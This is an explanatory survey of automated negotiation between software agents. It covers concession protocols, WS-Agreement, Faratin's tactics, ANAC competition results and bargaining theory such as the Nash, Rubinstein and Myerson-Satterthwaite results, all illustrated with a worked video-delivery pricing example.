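Under plain alternating offers, an agent may follow an offer with one that is worse for the other side. For example, a provider agent that has asked for $110 could then ask for $115. The monotonic concession protocol forbids this. Endriss's *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* describes the idea behind the protocol as perhaps the most natural picture of negotiation: each party first proposes something that suits it very well, then revises the proposal step by step.

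In the usual version for two agents, both make a proposal at the same time. They have a deal if either agent values the other's proposal at least as much as its own. Otherwise, each may stand still or concede by proposing something better for the other. Neither may make its proposal worse for the other. If both stand still in the same round, the negotiation fails.

The rules don't settle who should concede, or by how much. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed an answer in 1930, based on how willing each party is to risk a breakdown:

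willingness to risk conflict = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) ÷ (utility of own offer − utility of no deal)

The numerator is what an agent loses by giving in completely, and the denominator is what it loses if the negotiation fails. An agent with a low ratio should concede, because it would lose much less by giving in than by letting the negotiation fail.

Suppose the consumer agent has offered $85 for 6-hour delivery and the provider agent has asked $120. No deal is worth zero to both.

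| | Consumer's utility | Provider's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer agent's offer, $85 | 45 | 5 |
| Provider agent's offer, $120 | 10 | 40 |
| Willingness to risk conflict | (45 − 10) ÷ 45 = 0.78 | (40 − 5) ÷ 40 = 0.875 |

The consumer agent has the lower figure, so under Zeuthen's rule it must concede just enough to make the provider agent's figure the lower one. If it offers $90, both figures are 0.75. If it offers $91, its own figure is 0.744 and the provider agent's is 0.725. In whole dollars, the consumer agent therefore offers $91, and the provider agent must concede next.

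The rule also has a simple connection to the Nash product, the two utilities multiplied together. Write c₁ and p₁ for the consumer's and provider's utilities under the consumer agent's offer, and c₂ and p₂ for their utilities under the provider agent's. The consumer agent has the lower or equal willingness when

(c₁ − c₂) ÷ c₁ ≤ (p₂ − p₁) ÷ p₂

Both sides are 1 minus a fraction, so this is the same as c₂ ÷ c₁ ≥ p₁ ÷ p₂, and multiplying out gives c₂p₂ ≥ c₁p₁. The agent whose offer has the smaller product therefore concedes. Here the products are 225 for the consumer agent's offer and 400 for the provider agent's, so the consumer agent concedes. Its new offer of $91 raises its product to 429. The provider agent now has the smaller product and must lower its price to $118, which gives 456.

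If they continue in whole dollars, the agents make eight concessions each and meet at $105. Each party gains $25, and the product of their gains reaches its maximum of 625. With twenty-four-hour delivery, the product could be at most 400, with a gain of $20 each, so agents that follow the rule with full information also choose the delivery time that creates more surplus.

A good outside offer gives an agent more power in this protocol. If the consumer could buy 24-hour delivery elsewhere at $75, failing to reach a deal with this firm would still be worth 25 to it. Its willingness at the offers in the table would be 35 ÷ 20, or 1.75. A figure above 1 means the consumer would rather walk away than accept the other's offer. The provider agent would have to concede, and the talks would end near $92.50 instead of $105.

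The calculation depends on each agent knowing the other's utilities, which companies prefer to hide. An agent can check whether the other side's new proposal is worse for it than the last one. Without the other's figures, though, it cannot compute the other's willingness to risk conflict, and it can break the protocol by accident. A consumer agent that moves from $80 for 24 hours to $95 for 6 hours may think it has conceded $15, but the provider's gain falls from $20 to $15 because the faster work costs $20 more.

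Agents could declare their figures, but they could then gain by lying. If the consumer agent claimed that 6-hour delivery was worth only $110, the same rule would set the price at $95, and the consumer's real gain would rise from $25 to $35. If the provider agent also lied and claimed a cost of $115, no price would seem acceptable to both, and the parties would lose a deal worth $50.

Honest agents that share their figures could skip the rounds and propose $105 immediately. The step-by-step version mostly helps explain why a party would accept the result, because each concession comes from the party that would lose more if the talks failed.

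### Templates and guarantees in WS-Agreement

Service companies also needed a standard form for the contract itself. Andrieux, Czajkowski and colleagues (2005) drafted one, *Web Services Agreement Specification (WS-Agreement)*, for the Global Grid Forum, which set standards for shared computing. They argue that a provider cannot advertise a fixed quality of service, because what it can promise depends on how busy its machines are at the time, so the consumer has to obtain a guarantee for each occasion.

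A WS-Agreement contract starts from a template. The video firm might publish one with two delivery times, a price for each and rules on which parts the customer may change. The consumer agent fills it in and sends it back as an offer, and the provider agent accepts or rejects it, though either side may start the process. The resulting agreement names the parties, describes the service and may include guarantee terms. A guarantee term sets a measurable objective, such as finishing within six hours, and attaches a business value to it, such as a penalty for lateness. It can also make the guarantee conditional, for instance on the customer uploading the video by noon.

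This protocol takes very few messages and reveals little about either agent. The consumer agent shows which option it wants, and the provider agent shows its menu but not its costs. The agents don't have to trust each other's promises, because software can monitor the agreement while the work is under way. They could still dispute the measurements, since the specification doesn't define how or where to measure the service.

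The standard's drafters said they would not define a negotiation protocol, though they wanted others to be able to build one on top. Hudert, Ludwig and Wirtz (2007) observed that the standard restricted the creation of an agreement to a simple request and response. If the provider writes the template and gives the final answer, it has most of the power. A consumer that would pay $105 for 6-hour delivery can respond to a listed price of $125 only by looking elsewhere.

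*WS-Agreement Version Negotiation 1.0* (Waeldrich, 2010) extends WS-Agreement so that the two sides can exchange offers and counter-offers before making the binding agreement. Each offer can limit what the reply may change. In one example, a customer asks for 128 computers with 8 gigabytes of memory each. The provider has only 96 of those free, so it offers them with 32 smaller machines at a lower price. The customer may accept, or take only the 96 and buy the rest elsewhere. If its needs change later, it can renegotiate the agreement.

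Nothing in this exchange is binding by default. An accepted offer shows that both sides are willing to sign, but the provider may still refuse when the consumer agent tries to create the agreement. FIPA's proposals, by contrast, commit the provider once the consumer agent accepts. Non-binding talks let the video firm discuss the same free servers with several customers, but one of them may settle on 6-hour delivery and then find the servers gone. Waeldrich allows additional rules that would make offers binding, and leaves compensation and bargaining strategies outside the specification.

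WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement Negotiation*, which documents a Java implementation, gives each offer one of four states: advisory, solicited, accepted or rejected. An advisory offer can still change, while a solicited one must be accepted or rejected, so an agent can distinguish an exploratory price from a final one.

According to StandICT.eu's *Grid Resource Allocation Agreement Protocol Working Group (GRAAP)*, the group published the basic specification in May 2007 and later issued a corrected version alongside the negotiation extension. The correction fixed only typos, so the core standard remained take-it-or-leave-it. Commercial practice is mostly take-it-or-leave-it too. Pittl and colleagues find that static markets, in which customers negotiate neither price nor quality, still dominate cloud computing.

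### A2A and AP2

Newer protocols for AI agents mostly deal with communication and payment. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together, and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and its address. Another agent sends the first a message, and both can track the resulting task until it is complete, has failed or needs more input.

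A2A as released in 2025 had no message types for an offer, a counter-offer or an award. In Google's announcement, "negotiation" between agents meant agreeing on a format for the user, such as text, a form or a video. Two companies could still run a Contract Net over A2A by putting the call for proposals and the bids inside ordinary messages. They would first have to agree on what those messages meant and when a bid became binding.

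The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, covers the purchase that follows a negotiation. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A cart mandate covers a specific purchase at a specific price. An intent mandate lets an agent buy later, when the user is absent, within limits such as a maximum price. Neither mandate contains rules for negotiating the price. An intent mandate could also weaken the consumer's bargaining position, because a provider agent that can read the signed maximum learns the consumer's reservation value.

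## How does a self-interested agent choose its offers?

A consumer agent that keeps its maximum price private still has to name a first price and decide how fast to raise it. In 1998 Faratin and colleagues proposed a way to do this for agents like those at BT, and researchers still use parts of it. Their agents compute offers with simple functions called tactics, each of which uses one kind of information to set a value for one item in the contract, such as the price. Time-dependent tactics use the time left before the deadline, resource-dependent tactics use the supply of another resource the agent needs, and imitative tactics use the other side's recent offers. None of these tactics requires the agent to know the other side's utilities.

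### Conceding by the clock

A time-dependent agent starts at or near its best price and reaches its reservation value at its deadline. At time t, it has conceded this share of the distance between them:

share conceded = k + (1 − k) × (t/T)^(1/b)

T is the agent's deadline, k is the share it gives away in its first offer, and b sets the shape of its concession curve. With b = 1, the agent concedes at a steady rate. With b below 1, it concedes little until the deadline is close. This is the Boulware tactic, named after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive who made unions a single firm offer. With b above 1, the agent is a Conceder and makes most of its concessions early.

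Suppose the agents in the video job negotiate only the price of 6-hour delivery, with a one-hour deadline and k = 0. The consumer agent starts at $70 and can go up to $130. The provider agent starts at $140 and can go down to $80. After half an hour, a linear consumer agent offers $100, a Boulware agent with b = 0.5 offers $85, and a Conceder with b = 2 offers $112.

Two linear agents meet at $105 after 58% of the time. Two Boulware agents also meet at $105, but only after 76% of the time, and two Conceders meet there after 34%. The price moves away from $105 when the tactics differ:

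| | Boulware provider | Linear provider | Conceder provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware consumer | $105 after 76% | $99 after 69% | $93 after 62% |
| Linear consumer | $111 after 69% | $105 after 58% | $99 after 48% |
| Conceder consumer | $117 after 62% | $111 after 48% | $105 after 34% |

The consumer pays least if its agent plays Boulware, whatever the provider agent does. The provider has the same incentive. Two self-interested agents that knew the results in this table would both play Boulware, and they would agree on the same price as two Conceders but take more than twice as long.

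The table leaves out the chance that negotiation fails, because both agents in it have the same deadline. Real agents don't know each other's deadlines. Suppose a very stubborn consumer agent with b = 0.1 has an hour, while the provider agent must settle within 40 minutes. After 40 minutes, the consumer agent is offering only $71, the provider agent cannot go below $80, and the two companies lose a deal worth $50. With b = 0.5, the consumer agent's offer would have reached $97 by then, so they would already have settled.

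Faratin and colleagues also give an exponential version of the curve, under which an agent concedes later when b is small. With k = 0.1 and b = 0.5, an agent has conceded about a third of its range by the halfway point under the formula above, and about a fifth under the exponential version.

### Conceding by supply

An agent can also tie its concessions to something other than time:

share conceded = k + (1 − k) × e^(−resource)

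The agent concedes less when it has more of a resource, such as the number of provider agents negotiating with the consumer agent. When k = 0, the consumer agent concedes 37% of its range and offers $92 if there is one provider agent, but concedes 5% and offers $73 if there are three, because it has other firms to turn to.

Another version keeps the time formula but changes the deadline during the negotiation. The deadline is the agent's patience, meaning the time it considers reasonable to spend on one partner, multiplied by the number of partners and divided by the average number of messages exchanged with each. The deadline therefore shortens as messages accumulate, and the agent hurries. With a patience of 20 minutes and four messages per partner, the deadline is 15 minutes for three partners and five minutes for one.

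Paurobally, Turner and Jennings (2003), in *Automating Negotiation for M-Services*, apply the same idea to mobile connections. In their example, a traveller crosses New York by taxi while the agent on his handheld computer negotiates for theatre tickets, a guided tour and a friend's company on the tour. In the old town the connection is average, so the agent can counter an offer of *Othello* at $70 by asking for *Hamlet* at $30. In the suburbs the connection gets worse, so the agent suspends the two less urgent negotiations and sends a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $60 for *Othello*.

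### Copying the other side

An imitative agent concedes about as much as its opponent just did, which protects it from exploitation. If the provider agent cuts its price from $120 to $108 and the consumer agent's last offer was $90, a consumer agent using relative tit-for-tat multiplies its offer by 120/108 and offers $100. Under absolute tit-for-tat, it raises its offer by the same $12 to $102, possibly with a small random change so that the two agents don't get stuck. An averaged version copies the opponent's percentage change over several rounds. All three need a few earlier offers from the opponent, so the agent has to open with another tactic.

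Copying percentage concessions favours the consumer, whose prices start lower. If a consumer agent raises its offer from $80 to $88, an imitative provider agent that last asked for $130 multiplies its price by 80/88 and asks for about $118, giving up $12 in return for $8.

An agent can combine tactics by weighting them. Suppose a provider agent gives its time-dependent tactic three times the weight of its imitative one. If the first gives a price of $118 and the second $110, the agent asks for $116. Each item can have its own weights, so the agent might use the time-dependent tactic for the price and the imitative one for the penalty. Faratin and colleagues use "strategy" to mean the rule that changes these weights during a negotiation. An agent with plenty of time might start with all the weight on Boulware and gradually move it to Conceder as the deadline approaches. Events in one negotiation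 can also change the weights in another, for example when talks with a rival firm fail.

### The 1998 experiments

The formulas alone could not show which tactic would earn most, since that depends on the opponent and the deadline. Faratin and colleagues therefore ran a tournament between one consumer agent and one provider agent that negotiated only over price. The two price ranges always overlapped, so a deal was always possible. They used nine groups of tactics, three from each family:

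- Boulware, linear and Conceder;
- three resource-dependent tactics that differed in their patience;
- relative, random absolute and averaged tit-for-tat.

Every group on one side met every group on the other, making 81 pairings. Each pairing ran in two hundred environments with long deadlines and another two hundred with short ones. Each agent had its own randomly chosen deadline.

In the first runs consumer agents earned more than provider agents with every tactic, which the researchers had not expected. They traced part of the gap to the percentage tit-for-tat described above and the rest to the rule that the consumer agent always opened. A Conceder provider agent made its first offer one step later, when its formula already required it to concede most of its range. The gap disappeared once the researchers chose the opening side at random.

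When deadlines were long, the linear tactic and the more patient resource-dependent tactics, which also concede at a fairly steady rate, earned most. The imitative tactics followed closely, then Boulware, which had been predicted to come first, and the Conceder types came last. Boulware agents did very well when they reached a deal but reached far fewer deals than the others. The Boulware agents in the main test were extremely rigid, and in further runs the tactic earned more as it became more linear.

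Boulware also lost its lead to Conceder on a measure that penalized every message, because Conceder settled in fewer rounds.

The benchmark is what each agent would have earned if both had declared their true reservation values and split the difference, which gives a price of $105 in the video job. The linear types earned more than this on average. In a negotiation over price alone, an agent can earn more than an even split only if its opponent earns less than that, so this result depends on the linear types facing opponents that concede more than they do.

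With short deadlines, most tactics made fewer deals and earned less. The Conceder came closest to maintaining its deal rate, and it overtook Boulware. The patient resource-dependent tactics did badly because they depended on the number of messages rather than the time left. The linear tactic was still the best, and the imitative tactics again earned respectable amounts.

With a reasonably long deadline, a provider agent also earned more by opening near the top of its range than near the bottom, though it needed more messages. In the video job, a linear provider agent with k = 0.5 opens at $110 instead of $140. Against a linear consumer agent that opens at $70, it settles at about $97 instead of $105.

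These rankings are averages against one mix of opponents. Faratin and colleagues expected a population of only Boulware agents to behave very differently, and they did not test combinations of tactics. *Determining Successful Negotiation Strategies*, by Matos, Sierra and Jennings, used an evolutionary approach to compare strategies against different types of opponent in different environments.

### Trading one item for another

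The price-only tests could not reward an agent for finding a better contract. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Issue Trade-Offs in Automated Negotiations*, propose a strategy for finding one. Before it concedes, the agent looks for other contracts worth just as much to it and proposes the one most similar to the other side's last offer. It gives up some utility only when such offers no longer bring the two sides closer.

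Suppose the consumer agent wants a gain of $25, which it can get from either 24-hour delivery at $75 or 6-hour delivery at $105. If the provider agent has just asked for $120 for 6-hour delivery, the second contract is closer to that request, so the consumer agent proposes it. The provider then gains $25 instead of $15, and the consumer still gains $25, without the consumer agent learning the provider's cost for either delivery time.

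Similarity is only a guide. If the provider agent had opened by asking $95 for 24-hour delivery, perhaps because its owner usually sells slow jobs, the consumer agent might have stayed with the 24-hour contract and missed the gain.

### When to accept

In the 1998 model, an agent accepts an offer that is worth more to it than the counter-offer it is about to send. If the consumer agent is about to offer $104 and the provider agent asks for $103, the consumer agent accepts. An offer that the agent refused earlier can become acceptable because the agent's own next offer is now worth less to it.

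Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, compared this rule with others in use. Some agents compare the offer with their own previous bid, some accept anything above a fixed score, and some accept once a set share of the time has passed. IAMhaggler, an entrant in the first Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), accepted any offer that scored at least 0.88 out of 1, and any offer within 2% of its own last or next bid.

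Near the deadline, an agent that waits for the other side to match its next offer may wait too long, and then both get nothing. An agent that accepts whatever is on the table at the end can do poorly against a stubborn opponent. Baarslag and colleagues therefore combined the rules. Their agent normally accepts only an offer that is better for it than its own next offer. In the last moments, it also accepts an offer as good as it can expect in the remaining time, based on the offers it received in an equally long period just before.

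Suppose three minutes of the hour are left and the provider agent has asked for between $112 and $115 over the previous three minutes. If the provider now asks for $110, the consumer agent accepts, even though its own next offer would have been $100.

To test such rules, the researchers took three of the best bidding strategies from the 2010 competition and replaced their acceptance rules with the ones under test. The opponents were all seven entrants of that year, modified so that they could not accept offers and only the rule under test could close a deal. The scenarios ranged from a laptop sale with 27 possible contracts to a grocery negotiation with 1,600, and each session lasted three minutes. The combined rules beat most of the simple ones.

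The 2010 rankings also support this. The top three agents used both time and utility to decide when to accept, and the next three used utility alone. Agent Smith, which came last, used both but had a programming mistake in its acceptance rule. This is weak evidence because there were only seven entrants and they also differed in how they bid.

### Guessing what the other side wants

*What to Bid and When to Stop* (Baarslag, 2014) divides a negotiating agent into a bidding strategy, an acceptance strategy and an opponent model, which estimates what the other side wants. Researchers can then replace one part at a time and see whether the agent earns more.

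An opponent model may estimate how the other side ranks contracts. A simple way is to count which terms the other side keeps in its offers. If a provider agent drops its price in every round but never moves from 6-hour delivery, the consumer agent can guess that the provider prefers the faster job.

An agent may also estimate how its opponent will concede. A quarter of the way through the video job negotiation, a Boulware provider agent asks for $136, a linear one for $125 and a Conceder for $110. A consumer agent that sees $110 can infer that it faces a Conceder, hold firm and wait for the price to fall. The inference may be wrong, since a linear provider agent with a cost of only $20 would also ask for $110 at that point.

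The other side can exploit an agent that reveals too much. Paurobally and colleagues warn that an agent could negotiate until it learns its opponent's preferences, pretend the connection has failed, and start again from a stronger position when the opponent's deadline is close.

An agent can also mislead an opponent that is trying to model its preferences. In the video job, the consumer agent might begin with several requests for 24-hour delivery and then agree to six hours as if this were a concession. A provider agent that believed this might lower its price in return.

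The competition made deception its main theme in 2026. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), an agent's score has two parts:

score = (own utility − utility of no deal) ÷ (best possible utility − utility of no deal) + own model's accuracy ÷ sum of both models' accuracies

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent's estimated ranking of contracts matches the opponent's true ranking. If the agents in the video job settle at $105, and each agent's best possible price was its opening price, each gets 0.42 for the deal. If the consumer agent's model has an accuracy of 0.8 and the provider agent's 0.6, the consumer agent adds 0.57 and the provider agent 0.43. An agent can raise its share by modeling its opponent's preferences more accurately or by making its own harder to model.

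### What the competition shows about toughness

Before the competition, researchers mostly tested new strategies against simple opponents, including the 1998 time-dependent tactics. Each team also used its own set-up, which made results hard to compare. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, an analysis of the 2011 competition, gives both as reasons for holding it. In the competition, every agent meets the others in the same scenarios, and neither side knows the other's preferences. The scenarios vary in size and in how strongly the two sides' preferences conflict (*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, 2025).

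The practice rounds of the 2026 league included plain Boulware and linear agents, so they offer a fairly direct comparison. *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) covers 700 negotiations played on 7 May:

| Agent | Average score | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 5,075 | 0 | 6,401 | 10,000 |
| Organisers' default agent | 4,862 | 2,600 | 4,559 | 7,097 |
| Linear | 4,839 | 0 | 4,983 | 9,802 |

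Boulware had the highest average score, but it scored zero in about a quarter or more of its negotiations and the maximum of 10,000 in another quarter. The default agent never scored zero or 10,000. A company that buys thousands of small services might prefer the Boulware agent for its average, while one that needs a particular video tonight would probably prefer the default.

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) reports a different order in a smaller round on 20 March, where the default agent scored 5,155, Boulware 4,686 and linear 4,511. Boulware beat linear in both rounds, the reverse of the 1998 ranking. But the scores also include points for deception, so they don't measure toughness alone.

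Results also change with the opponents. The default agent came last, with a score of 1,245, on the closing leaderboard of the 2026 season, which covers 25,600 negotiations and appears on ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) page. The leader, ChangAgent, scored 5,154, and all but five of the listed agents scored above 4,000. The default agent now faced dozens of purpose-built rivals, although the scenarios had changed too. This leaderboard is separate from the official final, whose winners the organisers announced in August.

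The 2025 league was harder because one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its reward depended on the whole set of deals. In a job-hunting scenario, for example, it kept only its best offer. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report a tie for first place between RUFL and SAC Agent, each scoring 0.399. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals and estimated how likely each was. SAC Agent still used a time-dependent tactic much like those of 1998, but a reinforcement learning model, which improves by trial and error, set how fast it conceded.

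SAC Agent also bargained as if each negotiation were its last, as did UFunAtAgent, which finished third with a score of 0.382. That seems a poor assumption for a consumer agent with four more video firms to call, since it makes walking away look worse than it is. Aydoğan and colleagues note that it limits performance, but it also avoids a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of possible deals, and several of the more ambitious agents ran out of memory. Small differences in rank may not mean much, since UFunAtAgent had qualified eleventh out of twelve finalists, according to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025).

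Careful agents also do well in the competition's supply-chain league, where each agent runs a factory and negotiates with many suppliers or customers at once. A factory pays a penalty if it fails to deliver what it promised, so a missed deal in one negotiation can make another deal unprofitable. In 2025, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on simple rules suited to the market instead of elaborate opponent models. In the division where goods perish each day, three agents tied for first place with scores between 1.0892 and 1.0896. CostAverseAgent prioritized avoiding losses over making a profit, Rchan adjusted its targets to its estimate of the market, and AlmostEqualAgent offered to share the surplus to settle quickly. In the division with storable goods, the winner refused any price below its expected production and storage costs.

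AlmostEqualAgent's owner had many deals to close each day and paid for the ones it missed, so a quick, fair offer was worth more to it than it would be in a single sale. The agent's success therefore doesn't show that generosity is the best policy everywhere.

An agent seems able to bargain harder against human opponents. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes work by Green and Plunkett, who trained agents on records of eBay's Best Offer feature, where buyers and sellers haggle over a listed item. The agents achieved close to the best possible results for buyers and outperformed people by opening with more aggressive offers and bargaining for longer.

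## What does bargaining theory predict for self-interested agents?

Bargaining theorists work out what two agents would do if each chose the best reply to the other, whereas tournaments rank strategies against whichever opponents enter. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. Kraus points out that such an equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. A provider agent might threaten to walk away from any price below $129, but once the consumer agent has offered $105, the provider would lose $25 by walking away. Theorists of alternating offers therefore look for a perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy remains the best reply at every point in the talks.

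### Agents that know each other's figures

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) modeled the result of bargaining without modeling the offers. He assumed two rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences, and he set conditions that their deal should meet. No other available deal may be better for both. If their positions are identical, they must gain equally. Removing deals they did not choose must not change their choice.

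The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest Nash product. To prove this, we can rescale both people's utilities, since each scale is arbitrary, until the deal with the largest product gives each person 1. No available deal can then have a sum above 2, because some lottery between it and the deal that gives each person 1 would have a product above 1. Next, we add imaginary deals until the set is symmetrical, still with no sum above 2. In this larger set the parties must gain equally and waste nothing, so each gets 1. Removing the imaginary deals cannot change their choice, so each gets 1 in the original set too.

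For the video job, the rule gives 6-hour delivery at $105, with a gain of $25 each, the same deal the Zeuthen rule led to. Both companies can gain by switching from any 24-hour deal to a more expensive 6-hour one, so they don't dispute the delivery time. Nash showed more generally that when parties can pay each other, they pick the arrangement with the largest total gain and split that gain evenly.

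Agents that cannot pay each other may have to accept a smaller combined gain. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Bill gains so much from Jack's pen, toy and knife that Nash's solution has him compensate Jack with a ball, even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Departments that negotiate without a price, as most did at BT, could end up making similar trades.

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches the same even split in a game where each player chooses how tough to be and toughness increases the risk of a breakdown. The more risk-averse player gets a smaller share.

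Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed the offers themselves. Two players alternate with no deadline, and waiting makes any deal worth less to them. A patience of 0.9 means that a dollar one round later is worth 90 cents now. Suppose the consumer agent opens with a patience of 0.9 and the provider agent has 0.8. Let x be the consumer's share of the surplus when its agent proposes, and y the provider's share when the provider agent proposes. The provider agent accepts 0.8y now, because refusing would bring it y a round later. The consumer agent therefore keeps x = 1 − 0.8y, and by the same reasoning y = 1 − 0.9x. Solving the two equations gives Rubinstein's formula, in which d₁ is the opening player's patience and d₂ the other's:

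opening player's share = (1 − d₂) ÷ (1 − d₁d₂) = 0.2 ÷ 0.28 = 71%

The agents agree on the first offer. The consumer pays $94.29 and gains $35.71 of the $50 surplus. The agents again choose 6-hour delivery because the proposer keeps whatever it doesn't have to give the other side, so it wants the largest surplus.

If the provider agent opened, the price would be $97.86. Exchanging offers faster removes most of the advantage of opening. If the patience figures are for an hour's wait and the agents exchange offers every second, the price is about $96 whoever opens. Being more patient still gets an agent a better price.

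The split is more unequal when each round costs a fixed sum. If a round costs the consumer $1 and the provider $2, a consumer agent that makes the first offer gets the whole $50. If the costs are reversed, it gets only $1.

A known deadline changes the shares again. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) works backwards from the last round, in which the proposer can demand everything. Suppose the surplus shrinks by 10% each round and the consumer agent opens. With one round, it takes all $50. With two rounds, the provider agent could take all of the remaining $45 in the second, so the consumer agent must offer $45 in the first and keeps $5. With three rounds, the consumer agent keeps $45.50. The shares settle close to half only when there are many rounds.

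Fatima and colleagues also compared procedures for negotiating several issues. Discussing them as one package was best for each agent and was the only procedure that always gave a Pareto-optimal deal. If the video agents settled delivery separately from price, the provider agent would argue for delivery in 24 hours, and if it won, the companies would lose $10 of surplus.

### When both sides hide their figures

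These predictions fail if each agent must rely on the figures the other reports, because an even split of the declared surplus rewards lying, just as the Zeuthen rule does. A provider agent that adds $20 to its costs, claiming $100 for 6-hour delivery, raises the price to $115 and its gain to $35. It must also overstate the cost of 24-hour delivery, because the agents would choose that option if it reported the true $60. If the consumer agent also understates its values by $35, claiming that 6-hour delivery is worth $95, there is no deal.

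A designer might hope to find rules under which neither agent would want to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general none exist. Their theorem covers one seller and one buyer of a single item, such as a 6-hour video job, under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own figure, and the two figures are independent.
- Each figure could fall anywhere in a known range, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
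- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money.
- Each side takes part only if it expects not to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no negotiation protocol can ensure that agents playing equilibrium strategies reach a deal whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost and never otherwise. This includes alternating offers and sealed bids.

The proof first replaces the protocol with a referee. Each agent privately reports its figure to the referee, who works out what the agents would have done in the original game and imposes that result. If an agent could gain by lying to the referee, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game. So if the original strategies were in equilibrium, truthful reporting is also an equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider referees to whom agents tell the truth.

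Suppose the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anything from $50 to $150, and the referee orders a deal whenever the value is higher. A consumer agent with a value of $130 could claim $129. It would still get the job in 79% of cases, on the same terms as a true $129 consumer, and each deal would be worth a dollar more to it. To remove the incentive to understate its value, the referee must let a $130 consumer expect to gain about 79 cents more than a $129 consumer. The same reasoning applies to each dollar above $50, so a $130 consumer must expect to gain $32 more than a $50 consumer.

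That $32 is also the whole expected gain from trade with a $130 consumer. The same is true for the provider, so to keep both agents honest, the referee must give each of them the full gain from the deal. Averaged over all values and costs, that gain is $16.67 per meeting, so the referee would need $33.33, and an outsider would have to supply the difference.

### How much the agents lose

Without a subsidy, even the best possible rules miss some worthwhile deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example, such rules lead to a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least a quarter of the range, or $25.

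A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Both agents name a price at the same time, and if the consumer agent's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the provider agent asks for more than its cost and the consumer agent offers less than its value. For example, a provider agent with a cost of $80 asks for $95 and a consumer agent with a value of $130 offers $111.67, so they trade at $103.33. If the cost were $110, the provider agent would ask for $115, which is more than the consumer agent's offer, and they would miss a deal worth $20.

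The same distribution gives the average gain under other rules:

| Rules | When the agents trade | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents reveal their true figures | Value exceeds cost | $16.67 | 100% |
| Both name a price and split the difference | Value exceeds cost by $25 | $14.06 | 84% (27/32) |
| Fixed price of $100 | Cost is below $100 and value above it | $12.50 | 75% |
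| Provider agent makes one final offer | Value is at least halfway from cost to $150 | $12.50 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker sets the terms | Value exceeds cost by $50 | $8.33 | 50% |

Splitting the difference loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gain, because the missed deals are those with the smallest gains. A fixed price does nearly as well and needs no bargaining. McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gain when the median cost is below the median value.

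When the provider agent makes a final offer, it asks $115 for the video job, and the provider earns $35. The provider side collects two thirds of the gain under that rule, so it matters who writes the template in a take-it-or-leave-it system. The broker's row shows that a platform controlling the only route between the two agents earns most by blocking many deals that would have benefited them.

### Ways around the theorem

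The theorem depends on each of its conditions. One is that the parties don't know whether any deal is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the cost was between $70 and $90 and the value between $110 and $140, a fixed price of $100 would always produce a deal. Another is that the cost and value could fall anywhere in their ranges. If the cost could only be $80 or $140 and the value only $50 or $130, a fixed price of $105 would produce every worthwhile deal and no others.

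Garratt and Pycia find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a strong enough effect on what they will pay. This result is less likely to apply to a large company buying one $105 job, because the sum is too small to make the company cautious.

Who owns the item at the start also matters. Lecture notes from Ohio State University consider two parties that each own half of an item and value it at anything from zero to a known maximum. The party that reports the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that value. Neither knows whether it will be buying or selling, so the temptations to understate and overstate balance, and the item always goes to whoever values it more. Two companies that jointly own a server could share its busy hours this way, whereas in the video job one side owns all the servers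 at the start.

More competition also helps. According to the textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the loss per trader shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so hidden costs are a much smaller problem for a consumer agent that can approach 50 video firms.

If agents can detect lies, they can punish the liars. Kraus describes data servers that report private information before they negotiate over where to store data. The group punishes any server it catches lying, so servers do better by reporting honestly. Agents can more easily check facts that leave a record, such as how often customers request a file, than what a video is worth to a company.

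### When misstating goals pays

An agent can also lie about what it wants. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied agents that declare their goals and then divide the work to maximise the Nash product. In one example, two agents want to rearrange stacks of blocks. Each would need eight moves to reach its goal alone, but together they can reach both goals in eight moves. If both are honest, each makes four moves and saves four.

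Suppose one agent claims a looser goal that it could reach alone in two moves. It now makes only two moves under the agreement, and the other agent makes six. The liar saves six moves instead of four, and the other agent saves two. The liar still gets what it wants, because the only arrangement that satisfies both the other agent and the false goal also satisfies the liar's true goal.

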